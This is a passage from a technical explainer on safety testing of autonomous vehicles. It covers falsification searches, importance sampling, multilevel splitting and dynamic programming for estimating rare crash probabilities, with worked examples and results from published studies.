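Adaptive stress testing also took many more runs than the 300 used for evaluation. Before the main experiment, Warner and colleagues tried 15 combinations of settings with 300 runs each, for a total of 4,500 runs, more than twice as many as in the Monte Carlo test. One setting was the learning rate, which determines the size of each correction to the network. At a rate of 0.0003, 96% of runs ended in a collision, but at either 0.001 or 0.00005, only 3% did. Reducing the fixed part of the penalty from 10,000 to 500 cut the collision rate from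 96% to 45% but made the runs more probable, which is consistent with the left-turn example.

The diffusion method's collision rate is low, but it is still a large improvement over Monte Carlo sampling. None of the 2,000 Monte Carlo runs had a collision, which is compatible with a collision rate of up to about 0.15%, so the diffusion method raised the rate at least twentyfold. Warner and colleagues examined each of the diffusion method's nine collisions. To avoid four of them, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically can. The researchers attributed the other five to the planner.

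This is good evidence that a search can find failures in a commercial planner without splitting the problem, but it covers only one manoeuvre, with noise on the position of one vehicle. When Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in point by 5 metres in either direction, the trained policy caused a collision in all 100 runs for each shift, but 5 metres is a small change. A limit on total simulation time cut the training short, so both methods might have done better with more time. The experiment didn't vary the number of vehicles or the length of the run, so it can't show how the computing effort grows with either. Torc Robotics, a driverless-truck company, funded the work and employs three of the authors.

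### When a large space is easier than it looks

Even this small scene has two noise values at every time step, so the search space was large. The searches may still have worked because few of those values matter. The effective dimension of a problem is the number of variables, or combinations of variables, that the robustness depends on. It is three in the earlier example, where a crash depends on three of 100 position errors.

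Random embeddings exploit this without requiring the tester to know which three. The tester fills a table A of 100 rows and three columns with random numbers, searches over only three numbers y, and simulates the disturbances

x = Ay

For any target values of the three important errors, this gives three equations in three unknowns. Because the coefficients are random, the equations have a solution with probability one, so the three-dimensional search can reach every combination that matters. The same holds if the important quantities are three weighted sums of all 100 errors. y needs at least as many entries as the effective dimension, which the tester may not know. Corso and colleagues cite work from 2017 that applied this technique to falsification.

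The guarantee assumes that the remaining variables don't affect the robustness and that the disturbances have no limits. In practice the disturbances are limited, and Ay may contain a position error of 40 metres, which is outside the permitted range. Cutting such values back to that range also changes the three important errors, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Random embeddings are also poorly suited to finding the most likely failure, because the probability of a run depends on all 100 errors even if the crash depends on only three. Suppose that each error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A search whose embedding sets the 97 irrelevant errors to about 1 or −1 will still find a crash, but the run's probability density will be lower by a factor of e⁴⁸·⁵, or about 10²¹, than if those errors were zero.

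A problem can also be easy when every variable matters, provided that their effects add up. Suppose the robustness is

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₀₀(x₁₀₀)

and the tester wants to try ten values of each variable. One baseline run and nine changes to each variable, made one at a time, determine every term. That is 901 runs instead of 10¹⁰⁰, or about 12 hours on the truck simulator. The tester then picks the best value of each variable separately, and the 2¹⁰⁰ dips from earlier are no obstacle. If every pair of variables can also interact, the number of runs rises to 401,851, or about 219 days, which is slow but nowhere near exponential. An additive surrogate makes this assumption when it fits a model to past runs. Gaussian processes can take this form, and each part then has to learn about only one or two variables.

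Driving often breaks the assumption that effects add up. If a car crashes only when it misclassifies an object in five frames in a row, changing one frame at a time never has any effect, so an additive model would assign no effect to any frame. The smallest distance between vehicles during a run isn't a sum over time either, so an error at one moment may not change it unless the vehicles are already close.

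The samplers that Viswanadha and colleagues tested use a weaker version of the same idea. They divide the range of each variable into N intervals and score each interval separately, so D variables need N × D scores instead of Nᴰ. In the test scenario, five other vehicles approached an intersection, and the rules required the tested car to stay at least 5 metres from each. The standard sampler found no failures when a run had to break all five rules to count as one. A new sampler tracked which rules each run broke, so it could build on runs that broke only some of them. It found runs that broke four rules with one simulator and all five with five simulators, as long as it had an order of priority for the rules. Both samplers score the variables separately, so the improvement probably came from splitting up the objective.

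The truck study allows a rough check on effective dimension. Warner and colleagues took 300 noise sequences that had caused collisions in adaptive stress testing and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most. The first three components explained only about 40% of the variance, apparently for the noise along the road. Three numbers therefore don't describe the failures well, which looks like evidence against a low effective dimension.

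However, the analysis measures how the failures differ from one another, not what causes them. If three errors out of 100 determine whether the truck crashes, those three will be similar in every failing run, while the other 97 can vary freely. The first three components would then explain about 3% of the variance, even though the effective dimension is three. The sequences also came from a single policy that had converged on one pattern, so they don't represent the full range of the planner's failures.

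Another result from the study fits better with a simple structure. Warner and colleagues grouped the components into three clusters and reconstructed a typical noise sequence from each. These sequences caused collisions in every scenario tested. The components were also largest just before impact, which suggests that a short stretch of the run matters most. A direct test would be to set all errors outside that stretch to zero and check whether the truck still crashes.

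### Falsifiers that use generative models

Two studies replaced the usual search with a generative model and tested it on the contest's benchmarks. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gave a language model the safety rule, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the results of up to ten recent runs, and asked it for one new input at a time. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) trained a diffusion model on random inputs and the trajectories they produce, then steered its samples towards failure with a second network that predicts how close an input will come to breaking the rule.

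Both compared their results with FReaK, which had the best result of any 2025 contest tool on 20 of the 21 rules in the language-model study. FReaK fits approximate linear equations to the system's motion and uses them to calculate which input should break the rule. The table shows the number of successful attempts out of ten, with the average number of simulations per success in brackets.

| Rule | Random search | FReaK | Language model | Diffusion model |
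|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays below 120 mph for 20 seconds | 0 | 10 (4.8) | 10 (1.0) | 0 |
| First gear, once engaged, lasts 2.5 seconds | 1 (923) | 10 (8.7) | 0 | 0 |
| Five cars in a line keep their distance | 7 (338) | 10 (110.5) | 10 (9.0) | 10 (18.1) |
| Last two cars regularly keep 8 units apart for 5 seconds | 0 | 10 (176.7) | 5 (58.6) | 3 (25.3) |

The contest allows 1,500 simulations per attempt, while the language model had 100 and this version of the diffusion model had 46. The diffusion figures leave out the 4,000 training examples, which would take about 52 hours to generate at the truck simulator's speed. Khandait and colleagues point out that one trained model can be reused for many rules about the same system.

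The speed rule shows that the number of dimensions can matter little. The search has ten dimensions, seven for throttle values and three for brake values. Full throttle throughout brings the car to 120.2 mph within the 20 seconds, barely over the limit, so the failures lie in a tiny region that random search never hit. The language model went directly to that region because it could use information about what a throttle does. When Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave a smaller model only numbered inputs and robustness values, it needed 25.2 simulations on average and failed once in ten attempts. With the names and the rule, it needed an average of 1.4. The benchmark has also been public for about a decade, so the models' training data may include it.

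The language model had the best result, or tied for it, on 14 of the 21 rules. Meaningful names did not help it on the gear rule, where robustness was flat. On one rule about a neural-network controller, it succeeded in one of ten attempts, while random search succeeded every time, with an average of 38.6 simulations.

Khandait and colleagues prove a result that explains the diffusion model's failure on the gear rule. Their method multiplies the probability of each sample by exp(βS), where S is the predicted closeness to failure and β sets the strength of the steering. If every failure scores at least m higher than every safe run, and failures originally have probability p, their share of the new samples is at least

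1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)·exp(−βm))

For p = 10⁻⁶, half of the samples are failures when βm is 13.8, so rarity is a small problem for a search with a perfect score. But the network has to learn the score from past runs, and if nearly all of them have the same robustness, it has no basis for ranking one input above another.

The diffusion model did best on a benchmark in which a tractor with a trailer has to reach a parking position. The rule being tested says the vehicle never gets there, so a successful manoeuvre counts as a violation. A run lasts up to 500 seconds, with a speed and a steering angle set every 0.25 seconds, so the search may have to choose up to 4,000 numbers. The diffusion model succeeded in all ten attempts at each of six layouts, with an average of 20 to 56 simulations. FReaK matched that success rate on two layouts and succeeded one to eight times on the others. The comparison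 somewhat favours the diffusion model, which could use a detailed measure of progress towards the goal, whereas FReaK had only the rule itself. When trained on 500 examples instead of 4,000, the diffusion model failed every attempt on two of the layouts. In each of the diffusion model's benchmarks, the search controlled two inputs to a single vehicle. Even in the line of five cars, it drove only the first, and the others followed fixed rules.

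## How can a very small failure probability be estimated?

A search can find a crash without showing how often crashes happen. In the truck study, adaptive stress testing made nearly every run end in a collision, but only by making extreme position errors common. A tester has to correct for these changed odds to estimate a failure probability from such runs. Importance sampling does this by weighting each run. Multilevel splitting needs no weights because it keeps the original odds. It approaches the rare failure through a series of more common events.

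### Changing the odds

In importance sampling, the tester draws runs from a proposal distribution q, chosen to make failures common, instead of from the disturbance model p. A safe run still counts as 0, but a failing run τ counts as its likelihood ratio, p(τ)/q(τ), instead of as 1. If the proposal makes a failing run 400 times as likely as it really is, that run counts as 1/400. The average is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability because

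P(failure) = Σ 1{τ ends in failure} · p(τ) = Σ q(τ) · 1{τ ends in failure} · p(τ)/q(τ)

Both sums cover all trajectories, and the last one is the average value of a run drawn from q. The only condition is that q gives nonzero probability to every failing run that can really happen.

In the ten-step left turn from earlier, the car crashes if the other driver makes a major speed-up at the first step or medium speed-ups at the first two. Suppose the tester changes only the first step, raising the probability of a major speed-up from 0.001 to 0.4 and that of a medium speed-up from 0.01 to 0.4. About 32% of runs now crash. To correct for this, the tester weights each crash by the first speed-up's original probability divided by its new one, which is 0.001/0.4 = 0.0025 for a major speed-up and 0.01/0.4 = 0.025 for a medium one. The average weight over all runs, counting runs without a crash as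 zero, is then the correct failure probability, 0.00089. Estimating it to within 10% takes 418 runs, compared with about 113,000 for plain Monte Carlo.

Much of the remaining error comes from the pair of medium speed-ups. This pair accounts for only 9% of the failure probability, but it appears in one run in 300, and each appearance is weighted ten times as heavily as the other crash.

The ideal proposal is the failure distribution f. Every run drawn from f fails and has the same likelihood ratio, P(failure), so a single run would give the exact answer. The tester has to approximate f because nobody can write it down in advance. The ideal is slightly different if the simulator has its own chance events, so that the same disturbances x cause a crash only some of the time. Corso and colleagues give the best proposal in that case as proportional to p(x)·√P_fail(x), where P_fail(x) is the chance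 that x ends in failure.

### Learning a proposal from failures

The cross-entropy method is a way to approximate f. The tester chooses a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves with an adjustable centre, and looks for the member q_θ closest to f. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(f/q_θ) over runs drawn from f. Only q_θ depends on θ, so the closest member is the one with the highest average of log q_θ under f. The tester can't sample from f, but can estimate this average by importance sampling. With runs τ₁, …, τ_N from the current proposal q, the new θ is the one that maximises

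(1/N) Σ 1{τᵢ ends in failure} · p(τᵢ)/q(τᵢ) · log q_θ(τᵢ)

When the proposal is a bell curve with a fixed spread, its new centre is the average of the failing runs, weighted by their likelihood ratios. The tester moves the proposal there, draws new runs and repeats the calculation.

If no run fails, the sum is zero for every θ and the method can't start. Testers usually start with an easier definition of failure instead. In each round, they treat a fixed share of the runs, those with the lowest robustness, as failures. Corso and colleagues give 1% to 20% as the usual range.

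Suppose a vehicle crashes if a single position error exceeds 4.5 standard deviations, which has a probability of 3.4 in a million. If the tester keeps the most extreme tenth of the runs in each round, the threshold is about 1.28 in the first round and 3.04 in the second, and it reaches 4.5 in the third. The centre of the proposal distribution moves from 0 to 1.76, 3.32 and then 4.70. A few thousand runs are enough for this, while plain Monte Carlo needs 294,000 on average to produce one crash.

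In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017) applied the method to a collision-control system that has to react when another vehicle cuts in. They modeled the other drivers using 403,581 real lane changes, each described by the other vehicle's speed, its distance and the time to collision. They fitted separate curves to different ranges of the data, because a single curve mostly fits ordinary driving and can be badly inaccurate at the extremes. They reported that the method sped up the evaluation by almost four orders of magnitude.

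*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) reports a much smaller gain. It tested perception and control together on a highway, and its adaptive importance sampling was 2 to 20 times faster than plain Monte Carlo. Huang and colleagues point out that rarer events leave more room for improvement, so the results aren't directly comparable. But it is also much easier to fit a proposal distribution to three numbers than to a long run.

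### When the weights degenerate

A run's likelihood ratio is a product over all its variables, so it can become very uneven when there are many. Suppose the disturbances are d independent bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the proposal shifts the centre of each by a. A run x then has the likelihood ratio

L(x) = exp(−a(x₁ + … + x_d) + da²/2)

Its average under the proposal is always 1. The average of its square is exp(a²) for one variable, and independent variables multiply, so

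E_q[L²] = exp(da²)

With 100 variables and a shift of 0.3, which would be hard to notice in any single variable, this is exp(9), or about 8,100. A typical run has a ratio of about 0.01, while a few runs have enormous ones. By a common rule of thumb, 8,100 such runs give as much information about an ordinary average as one run from the disturbance model.

How much this matters for a failure probability depends on the direction of the shift. Suppose a truck crashes when its 100 position errors add up to more than 30, which has a probability of 0.00135. Shifting every error by 0.3 moves the runs directly towards failure. The enormous ratios all belong to safe runs, which count as 0, so 339 runs are enough to estimate the failure probability to within 10%, compared with 74,000 for plain Monte Carlo.

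If the truck instead crashes when the sum of the first 50 errors exceeds the sum of the last 50 by at least 30, the crash probability is the same, but shifting all of the errors equally doesn't make a crash more likely. The same proposal now needs about 600 million runs, 8,100 times as many as plain Monte Carlo.

When the tester fits the proposal's centres to n failing runs, each variable unrelated to the crash still gets a random shift of about 1/√n. Across d such variables, these shifts multiply the mean squared ratio by about exp(d/n). With 50 failing runs, the factor is about 7 for 100 variables and about 500 million for 1,000.

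This may be one reason why proposals learned from past simulations can fail to converge when runs are long, a problem that Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) describe in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) discusses unstable likelihood ratios in high dimensions. Proposals that depend on the current state can need fewer parameters because they don't require a separate distribution for every time step.

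### Precise estimates that are too low

Importance sampling can give a wrong answer that looks precise, even with one variable. Suppose the vehicle in the earlier example crashes if the position error exceeds 4.5 to the right or a second limit to the left. The tester knows only about the crashes on the right and centres the proposal on 4.5. The table shows the typical result of 10,000 runs for three limits on the left.

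| Limit on the left | True failure probability | Typical estimate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.6 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% |
| −4.5 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 50% |
| −5.4 | 3.43 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.40 × 10⁻⁶ | 1% |

In all three cases, the relative error estimated from the runs is only 2.3%, because practically no runs land beyond the limit on the left. The estimate is still mathematically unbiased, since its average over all possible experiments equals the true value. With a limit of −5.4, a run beyond it on the left would have a likelihood ratio of about 10¹⁵, large enough to bring that average up to the true value, but the chance of drawing such a run is about 10⁻²³.

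*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result. As the failure becomes rarer, the true relative error grows exponentially, while the error the tester can measure very probably grows far more slowly.

To avoid this, the proposal has to cover all of the dominating points, which are roughly the locally most likely failures. If the disturbances follow a bell curve with centre λ and covariance matrix Σ, then for every failing x there has to be a dominating point a with

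(a − λ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − a) ≥ 0

and the set must contain no more points than this requires. For independent errors of equal spread, the condition has a simple geometric meaning. Draw a line from the centre to a, and a flat surface through a at right angles to it. The failure x must lie on or beyond that surface. In the one-variable example, the dominating points are 4.5 and the limit on the left.

Under some technical conditions, a mixture of bell curves around all of the dominating points has what Arief and colleagues call an efficiency certificate, which means that the number of runs needed for a given relative error grows no faster than a power of log(1/p), where p is the failure probability. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) note in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that this property is usually called logarithmic efficiency. For example, if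 crashes happen only on the right, a relative error of 10% takes 509 runs with a limit of 4.5 and 687 with a limit of 6, although the failure probability falls from 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* also includes a two-variable test with two dominating points. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one of them. Its estimates were about 50% too low, even though the measured relative error was below 5% in most cases. With two bell curves, the method was accurate. A tester who knows how many separate kinds of failure there are can therefore fix the problem easily, but in a black-box test, the tester usually has to find that out.

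### Are all the dominating points necessary?

Finding every dominating point can take an impractical amount of computation in high dimensions. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* that finding them all is often unnecessary.

In the last row of the table, for example, ignoring the crashes on the left makes the estimate only 1% too low. But a run has a tiny chance of a ratio of 10¹⁵, which raises the variance so much that a calculation based on variance gives about 10²¹ as the number of runs needed for a relative error of 10%. Bai and colleagues propose a different criterion, probabilistic efficiency, which is met if the estimate is likely to be close to the truth after a moderate number of runs. They prove that, as failures become rarer, covering only the most significant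 dominating points is enough to meet it.

This is a good argument against requiring the tester to find every point, but it depends on the tester having found the most significant ones. In the table's first row, the tester has missed the likelier kind of crash and underestimates the failure probability by 98%. The simulations look just like those in the last row, so a tester using black-box search can't tell the two cases apart. Bai and colleagues, all four of whom also worked on *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, present their criterion as a complement to the older ones, which they consider safer when finding all of the points is practical.

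### Certifying an upper bound

Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation produces an upper bound on the failure probability instead of an estimate. It assumes orthogonal monotonicity, meaning that if a run fails, any run in which every disturbance is at least as extreme also fails. Under this assumption, a single safe run rules out failure in every run whose disturbances are all no more extreme. For example, if a car stays safe when the vehicle ahead brakes at 3 m/s² and then at 4 m/s², it must also stay safe when that vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² and then at 3 m/s².

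The tester first simulates a set of runs, using any sampler that produces some failures, and trains a neural network to tell failing runs from safe ones. The tester then adjusts the network's threshold until it classifies a run as safe only if the run lies in one of these boxes. All other runs count as possible failures. If the assumption holds, this region of possible failures contains every real failure, so its probability is at least the failure probability. An optimiser finds the region's dominating points, and importance sampling estimates the region's probability. This stage uses the network to classify runs, so the tester no longer needs the simulator.

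The certificate is therefore one-sided. At a chosen confidence level, the result won't be more than a chosen percentage below the true failure probability, but could be far above it. In the two-variable test, the upper bounds were valid even though the training runs came from the single bell curve that had missed one of the dominating points.

Arief and colleagues also tested a standard car-following model for 60 seconds behind a human driver whose acceleration changed randomly every four seconds. None of the 10,000 plain Monte Carlo runs ended in a crash. In one setting, the boxes alone gave a jagged region with 5,644 dominating points, and the neural network reduced that number to 42. They estimate that checking whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸ would take about 400 seconds with their method, compared with 3.7 months for plain Monte Carlo.

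Monotonicity is plausible here because harder braking by the vehicle in front is nearly always more dangerous, but it is less plausible for the left turn. If the other driver speeds up even more, they may reach the junction before the car begins to turn, and the car will wait. A safe run then doesn't guarantee that milder ones are safe, so the certificate doesn't apply.

Upper bounds also don't help much in deciding which of two versions of a system is safer, because either bound may be loose. In *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) therefore gave up the guaranteed upper bound to get a more accurate estimate. They used the network's ordinary boundary to find the dominating points, then counted only the runs that actually failed. To reach a relative error of 10%, they needed 43 times fewer runs than plain Monte Carlo in a driving test, and more than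 600 times fewer for a traffic-sign classifier. But this version could underestimate the failure probability without anyone noticing.

Both versions need failing runs to train the network. Corso and colleagues mention earlier versions of the same system as one source of such runs, since they fail more often and in related ways.

### Splitting by failure level

Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into several common ones. Before a vehicle collides, it must first come within 20 metres of the other vehicle, then within 10, then within 2. Let r be the robustness of a run and ε₁ > ε₂ > … > ε_K a series of levels, where the last is the threshold for failure. Then

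P(failure) = P(r < ε₁) · P(r < ε₂ | r < ε₁) · … · P(r < ε_K | r < ε_{K−1})

Each factor is a subproblem, and multiplying the factors gives the failure probability. This formula is exact because every run below one level is also below all the earlier ones, although Corso and colleagues describe it as an assumption. All of the error comes from estimating the factors.

A common version of the algorithm chooses the levels as it goes along:

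1. Draw N disturbance sequences from the disturbance model and simulate them.
2. Sort the runs by robustness. Keep the lowest tenth, for example, and set the next level at the highest robustness among them.
3. Copy randomly chosen survivors until there are N runs again.
4. Move each copy by a random walk of several steps. At each step, change the disturbances slightly and simulate the result. Reject the change if the run is no longer below the level. Otherwise, accept it with a probability that depends on how likely the new disturbances are compared with the old ones.
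5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches the threshold for failure. Multiply the shares of runs kept in each round, using the actual share of failures in the last one.

The random walk is necessary because the copies start out identical and add no information. The acceptance rule ensures that runs below the current level occur in the same proportions as under the disturbance model. The method therefore doesn't need likelihood-ratio weights, which can degenerate.

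Suppose the failure probability is 10⁻⁶ and there are six levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.1. The formula for plain Monte Carlo gives a squared relative error of 0.9/(0.1N) = 9/N at each level, where N is the number of runs per level. When the errors are small and independent, their squares add up to about 54/N. A relative error of 10% therefore takes 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 in all. On the truck simulator, this would take 18 days instead of 150 years. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ would take nine levels of 8,100 runs, or 72,900 in all.

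These figures assume that the samples are independent and take one run each, but each step of the random walk also takes a run. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) gives the total as N(1 + KT) runs for K rounds of T steps. Six levels involve five rounds, so with ten steps per round the total rises to 275,400 runs.

Copies of the same survivor will probably still resemble one another after ten steps. If this resemblance tripled the squared error at each of the last five levels, N would have to be 14,400 and the total would be about 734,000 runs, which would take 13 months on one machine. Plain Monte Carlo would still need 136 times as many runs.

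### Results in tests

Norden and colleagues used splitting to test OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from Comma AI. Splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of up to 10 compared with plain Monte Carlo. This is well short of the roughly 3,000-fold saving in the idealised example, but the saving depends on how rare the failure is. They improved the reduction to two orders of magnitude by combining splitting with importance sampling. They trained a normalizing flow on the output of splitting and used it to draw new runs. A normalizing flow is a neural network that can reshape a bell curve into a more complicated distribution.

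Sinha and colleagues developed this idea further in neural bridge sampling, which replaces the sharp cut-off at each level with a gradual one. In round k, a run's density is proportional to

p(x) · exp(−β_k · max(r(x) − ε, 0))

where ε is the threshold for failure. A failing run keeps its full density, while a safe run loses more the further it is from failing. The setting β_k starts at 0 and increases from round to round. Because the cut-off is gradual, the random walk can use the slope of the robustness to move towards failure instead of stepping blindly. A normalizing flow also reshapes the distributions from successive rounds to be more alike, which makes the ratios between them easier to estimate.

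The table gives the typical relative error over ten trials, calculated from the mean squared errors that Sinha and colleagues report. On each problem, all the methods had the same number of simulator queries, between 50,000 and 100,000.

| System | Variables | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing car | 2 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
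| Rocket landing, design 1 | 100 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 100 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing program 1 | 24 | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing program 2 | 24 | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Splitting worked well for the rockets, which had 100 variables describing gusts of wind. It did worse than plain Monte Carlo for the hill-climbing car, which had only two variables, because the car's failures form an irregular, sharply curved region that is hard for a random walk to explore.

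The car's controller had passed formal verification, but the proof covered only starts from rest, and adding a small random starting speed produced failures. For the rockets, neural bridge sampling, unlike plain Monte Carlo, could show with confidence that even the safer design would miss a 15-metre landing pad more than once in 100,000 attempts.

But neural bridge sampling needs the slope of the robustness, which a black-box simulator doesn't provide. For the racing programs, Sinha and colleagues estimated the slope from a Gaussian process fitted to past runs. The errors of 35% and 48% are much smaller than the other methods' but still large. Adaptive methods also need extra computation, which makes them a poor choice when failures are fairly common. In a two-variable test problem, plain Monte Carlo was more efficient for failure probabilities above about one in 1,000.

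The diffusion-based falsifier that Khandait and colleagues published in 2026 uses a similar exponential weighting to find failures rather than to estimate how likely they are.

### When the levels mislead

Splitting works only if the runs closest to failing are good starting points for reaching a failure. Under the contest's gear rule, nearly all runs have the same robustness, so the "lowest tenth" is arbitrary and there are no useful levels between ordinary runs and failures. The same can happen with the car that crashes only after five misclassified frames in a row. The tester can at least detect the problem in these cases, because the level stops falling.

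Separate kinds of failure are a more serious problem because splitting can miss one of them without any sign that it has. Suppose collisions have two causes, each with a probability of 10⁻⁶. One is following too closely, which shows up early as a short distance to the vehicle ahead. The other is a late perception error in runs that otherwise look normal. After the first cut, most of the surviving runs involve close following, and small changes to them won't produce the perception error.

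The random walk can reach the second cause only if the first sample includes a run close to it that also survives the cut. If such runs have a total probability of 10⁻⁵, a sample of 5,400 runs will include one only about 5% of the time. The other 95% of the time, the estimate will be about 10⁻⁶, half the true value. When the sample does include such a run, that run makes up 1/5,400 of the sample, about 19 times the true probability of such runs, so the estimate will probably be too high.

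Most repeated attempts would therefore give the same wrong answer. Arief and colleagues saw this kind of underestimate in their two-variable test, where splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. A tester who suspects a second cause can define a separate robustness measure for it, apply splitting once for each cause and add the results, as long as no run counts towards both. This requires some knowledge of how the system might fail, which a purely black-box test doesn't provide.

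## Can a long run be searched one step at a time?

Multilevel splitting divides the problem by how close a run comes to failing. A tester can also divide it by time, working out what a single step can do in each state and then linking the steps together. Doubling the length of a run squares the number of simulations needed to try every disturbance sequence, but it can only about double the work when the steps are analyzed separately.

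### One probability for each state

Suppose two runs of the left turn reach the same scene, with every vehicle in the same lane, at the same position and speed, and with the same turn signals on. The other driver braked on the way there in only one of the runs. If the process is Markov, meaning that the future depends only on the current state and on later disturbances, the chance of a crash from here on is the same in both runs, so the tester has to work it out only once.

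Let v(s) be the probability that a run now in state s will end in failure. It obeys a Bellman equation, named after the mathematician who coined "curse of dimensionality":

v(s) = 1 if s is a failure

v(s) = 0 if the run has ended safely in s

v(s) = Σ p(x | s) · v(s′) otherwise

The sum covers every disturbance x that can occur in s, and s′ is the state that x leads to. This form assumes the simulator has no other source of randomness. If runs have a time limit, the time remaining is part of the state.

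Dynamic programming solves the equation backwards. It sets v to 1 for the failures, then calculates v for the states one step before them, then for the states one step before those. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer consider the method particularly effective at finding failures because it can start from a failure and work back to what led to it.

Once v is known, it gives a rule for choosing disturbances:

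π(x | s) = p(x | s) · v(s′) / v(s)

This policy scales each disturbance's real probability by how much the disturbance changes the chance of failure. The new probabilities add up to one because, by the Bellman equation, the sum of p(x | s) · v(s′) equals v(s).

For example, suppose a run has two steps, and the car crashes only if a disturbance with a probability of 0.01 occurs at both. After the first disturbance, v is 0.01. At the start, v is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, because any other first step makes the run safe. The policy chooses the first disturbance with probability 0.01 × 0.01/0.0001 = 1, and the second with probability 0.01 × 1/0.01 = 1. Every run therefore crashes and has a likelihood ratio of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which is exactly the failure probability. Plain Monte Carlo would need about a million runs to estimate that probability to within 10%.

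When there are several ways to crash, the policy produces them in the right proportions. In the ten-step left turn from earlier, it begins with a major speed-up in 91% of runs and a medium one in 9%, which matches the failure distribution.

The general proof is short. Take a run with disturbances x₁, …, x_N that passes through the states s₀, …, s_N. Its probability under the policy is

Π π(x_t | s_{t−1}) = Π p(x_t | s_{t−1}) · v(s_t)/v(s_{t−1}) = [v(s_N)/v(s₀)] · Π p(x_t | s_{t−1})

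Every intermediate v appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so these cancel and only the first and last remain. If the run ends safely, v(s_N) is 0, so the policy never produces that run. If it ends in failure, v(s_N) is 1, and the expression becomes the run's real probability divided by v(s₀), the failure probability, which is the definition of the failure distribution.

A tester who knows v exactly does not need to sample to estimate the failure probability, because that probability is v(s₀). The policy is still useful for producing crashes to study, from any starting state where a crash is possible. If v is only approximate, the tester can correct for the errors by weighting the runs by their likelihood ratios, as long as the approximation is above zero wherever a failure is possible.

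### The effect of small errors

A very small error in v can still spoil the policy. In the two-step example, suppose the approximation assigns 0.0001 instead of 0 to the safe state that follows an uneventful first step. An uneventful step is 99 times as likely as the disturbance, so the policy now chooses it about half the time, and those runs do not crash. The weighted estimate is still correct, because each crash now counts as about 0.0002.

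Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer tested the method on the left turn with one other vehicle and a range of starting positions. They divided position and speed into 15 values each to make the number of states finite. They compared the resulting policy with three other ways of choosing disturbances: the real probabilities, equal probabilities for all seven options, and a distribution fitted by the cross-entropy method. They calculated the failure rates from 1,000 runs per method and the log-likelihoods from 100 failures.

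| Method | Failure rate | Average log-likelihood of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 0.008 | −0.311 |
| Uniform sampling | 0.050 | −5.291 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.009 | −0.452 |
| Dynamic programming | 0.167 | −0.656 |

The log-likelihoods appear to be averages per step. If seven options are sampled with equal probability, the average logarithm of their real probabilities is −5.27, almost exactly the figure for uniform sampling. Over ten steps, the failures from dynamic programming would then be about 10²⁰ times as likely as those from uniform sampling, whereas the failure rates differ by a factor of only 3.3.

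The cross-entropy method did no better than Monte Carlo, within the margin of error. Its fitted distribution apparently didn't depend on the state, so it could make speed-ups more common but couldn't adjust their timing to the state.

An exact policy would have produced a crash in every run that started from a state where a crash was possible. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer don't explain why theirs produced one in only one run in six. Some starting positions may have allowed no crash. The coarse grid is another likely cause. If its 15 speeds ran from zero to the drivers' desired speed of 29 m/s, they were about 2 m/s apart, while a major speed-up changes a vehicle's speed by only 0.54 m/s in one step. The approximation would then have mixed safe and dangerous states together. If 16% of the remaining runs lost the chance of a crash at each of ten steps, that would be enough to reduce the failure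 rate from 1 to 0.17.

The failures were also less likely than those from Monte Carlo, which are true samples from the failure distribution. This isn't necessarily an error, because Monte Carlo crashes usually begin from positions where crashing is easy, whereas the policy pushes toward a crash from every position it is given.

The comparison leaves out the work of calculating v. Two vehicles with 900 states each have 810,000 joint states, and trying seven disturbances in each takes 5.7 million simulated steps. That is as much simulation as 567,000 runs of ten steps, in which Monte Carlo would find about 4,500 crashes. For a failure this common, the method saves little, if any, simulation. But calculating v takes the same number of steps however rare the failure is. With a failure probability of 10⁻⁸, 567,000 Monte Carlo runs would probably find no failures.

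### What dynamic programming needs from the simulator

With dynamic programming, computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables instead of the length of the run. Each vehicle in the experiment had 15 positions, 15 speeds, two lanes and two turn-signal settings, which gives the 900 states. Five vehicles would have 900⁵ combined states, or about 6 × 10¹⁴. At a billion states a second, a single pass through them would take about a week if only one disturbance were tried in each.

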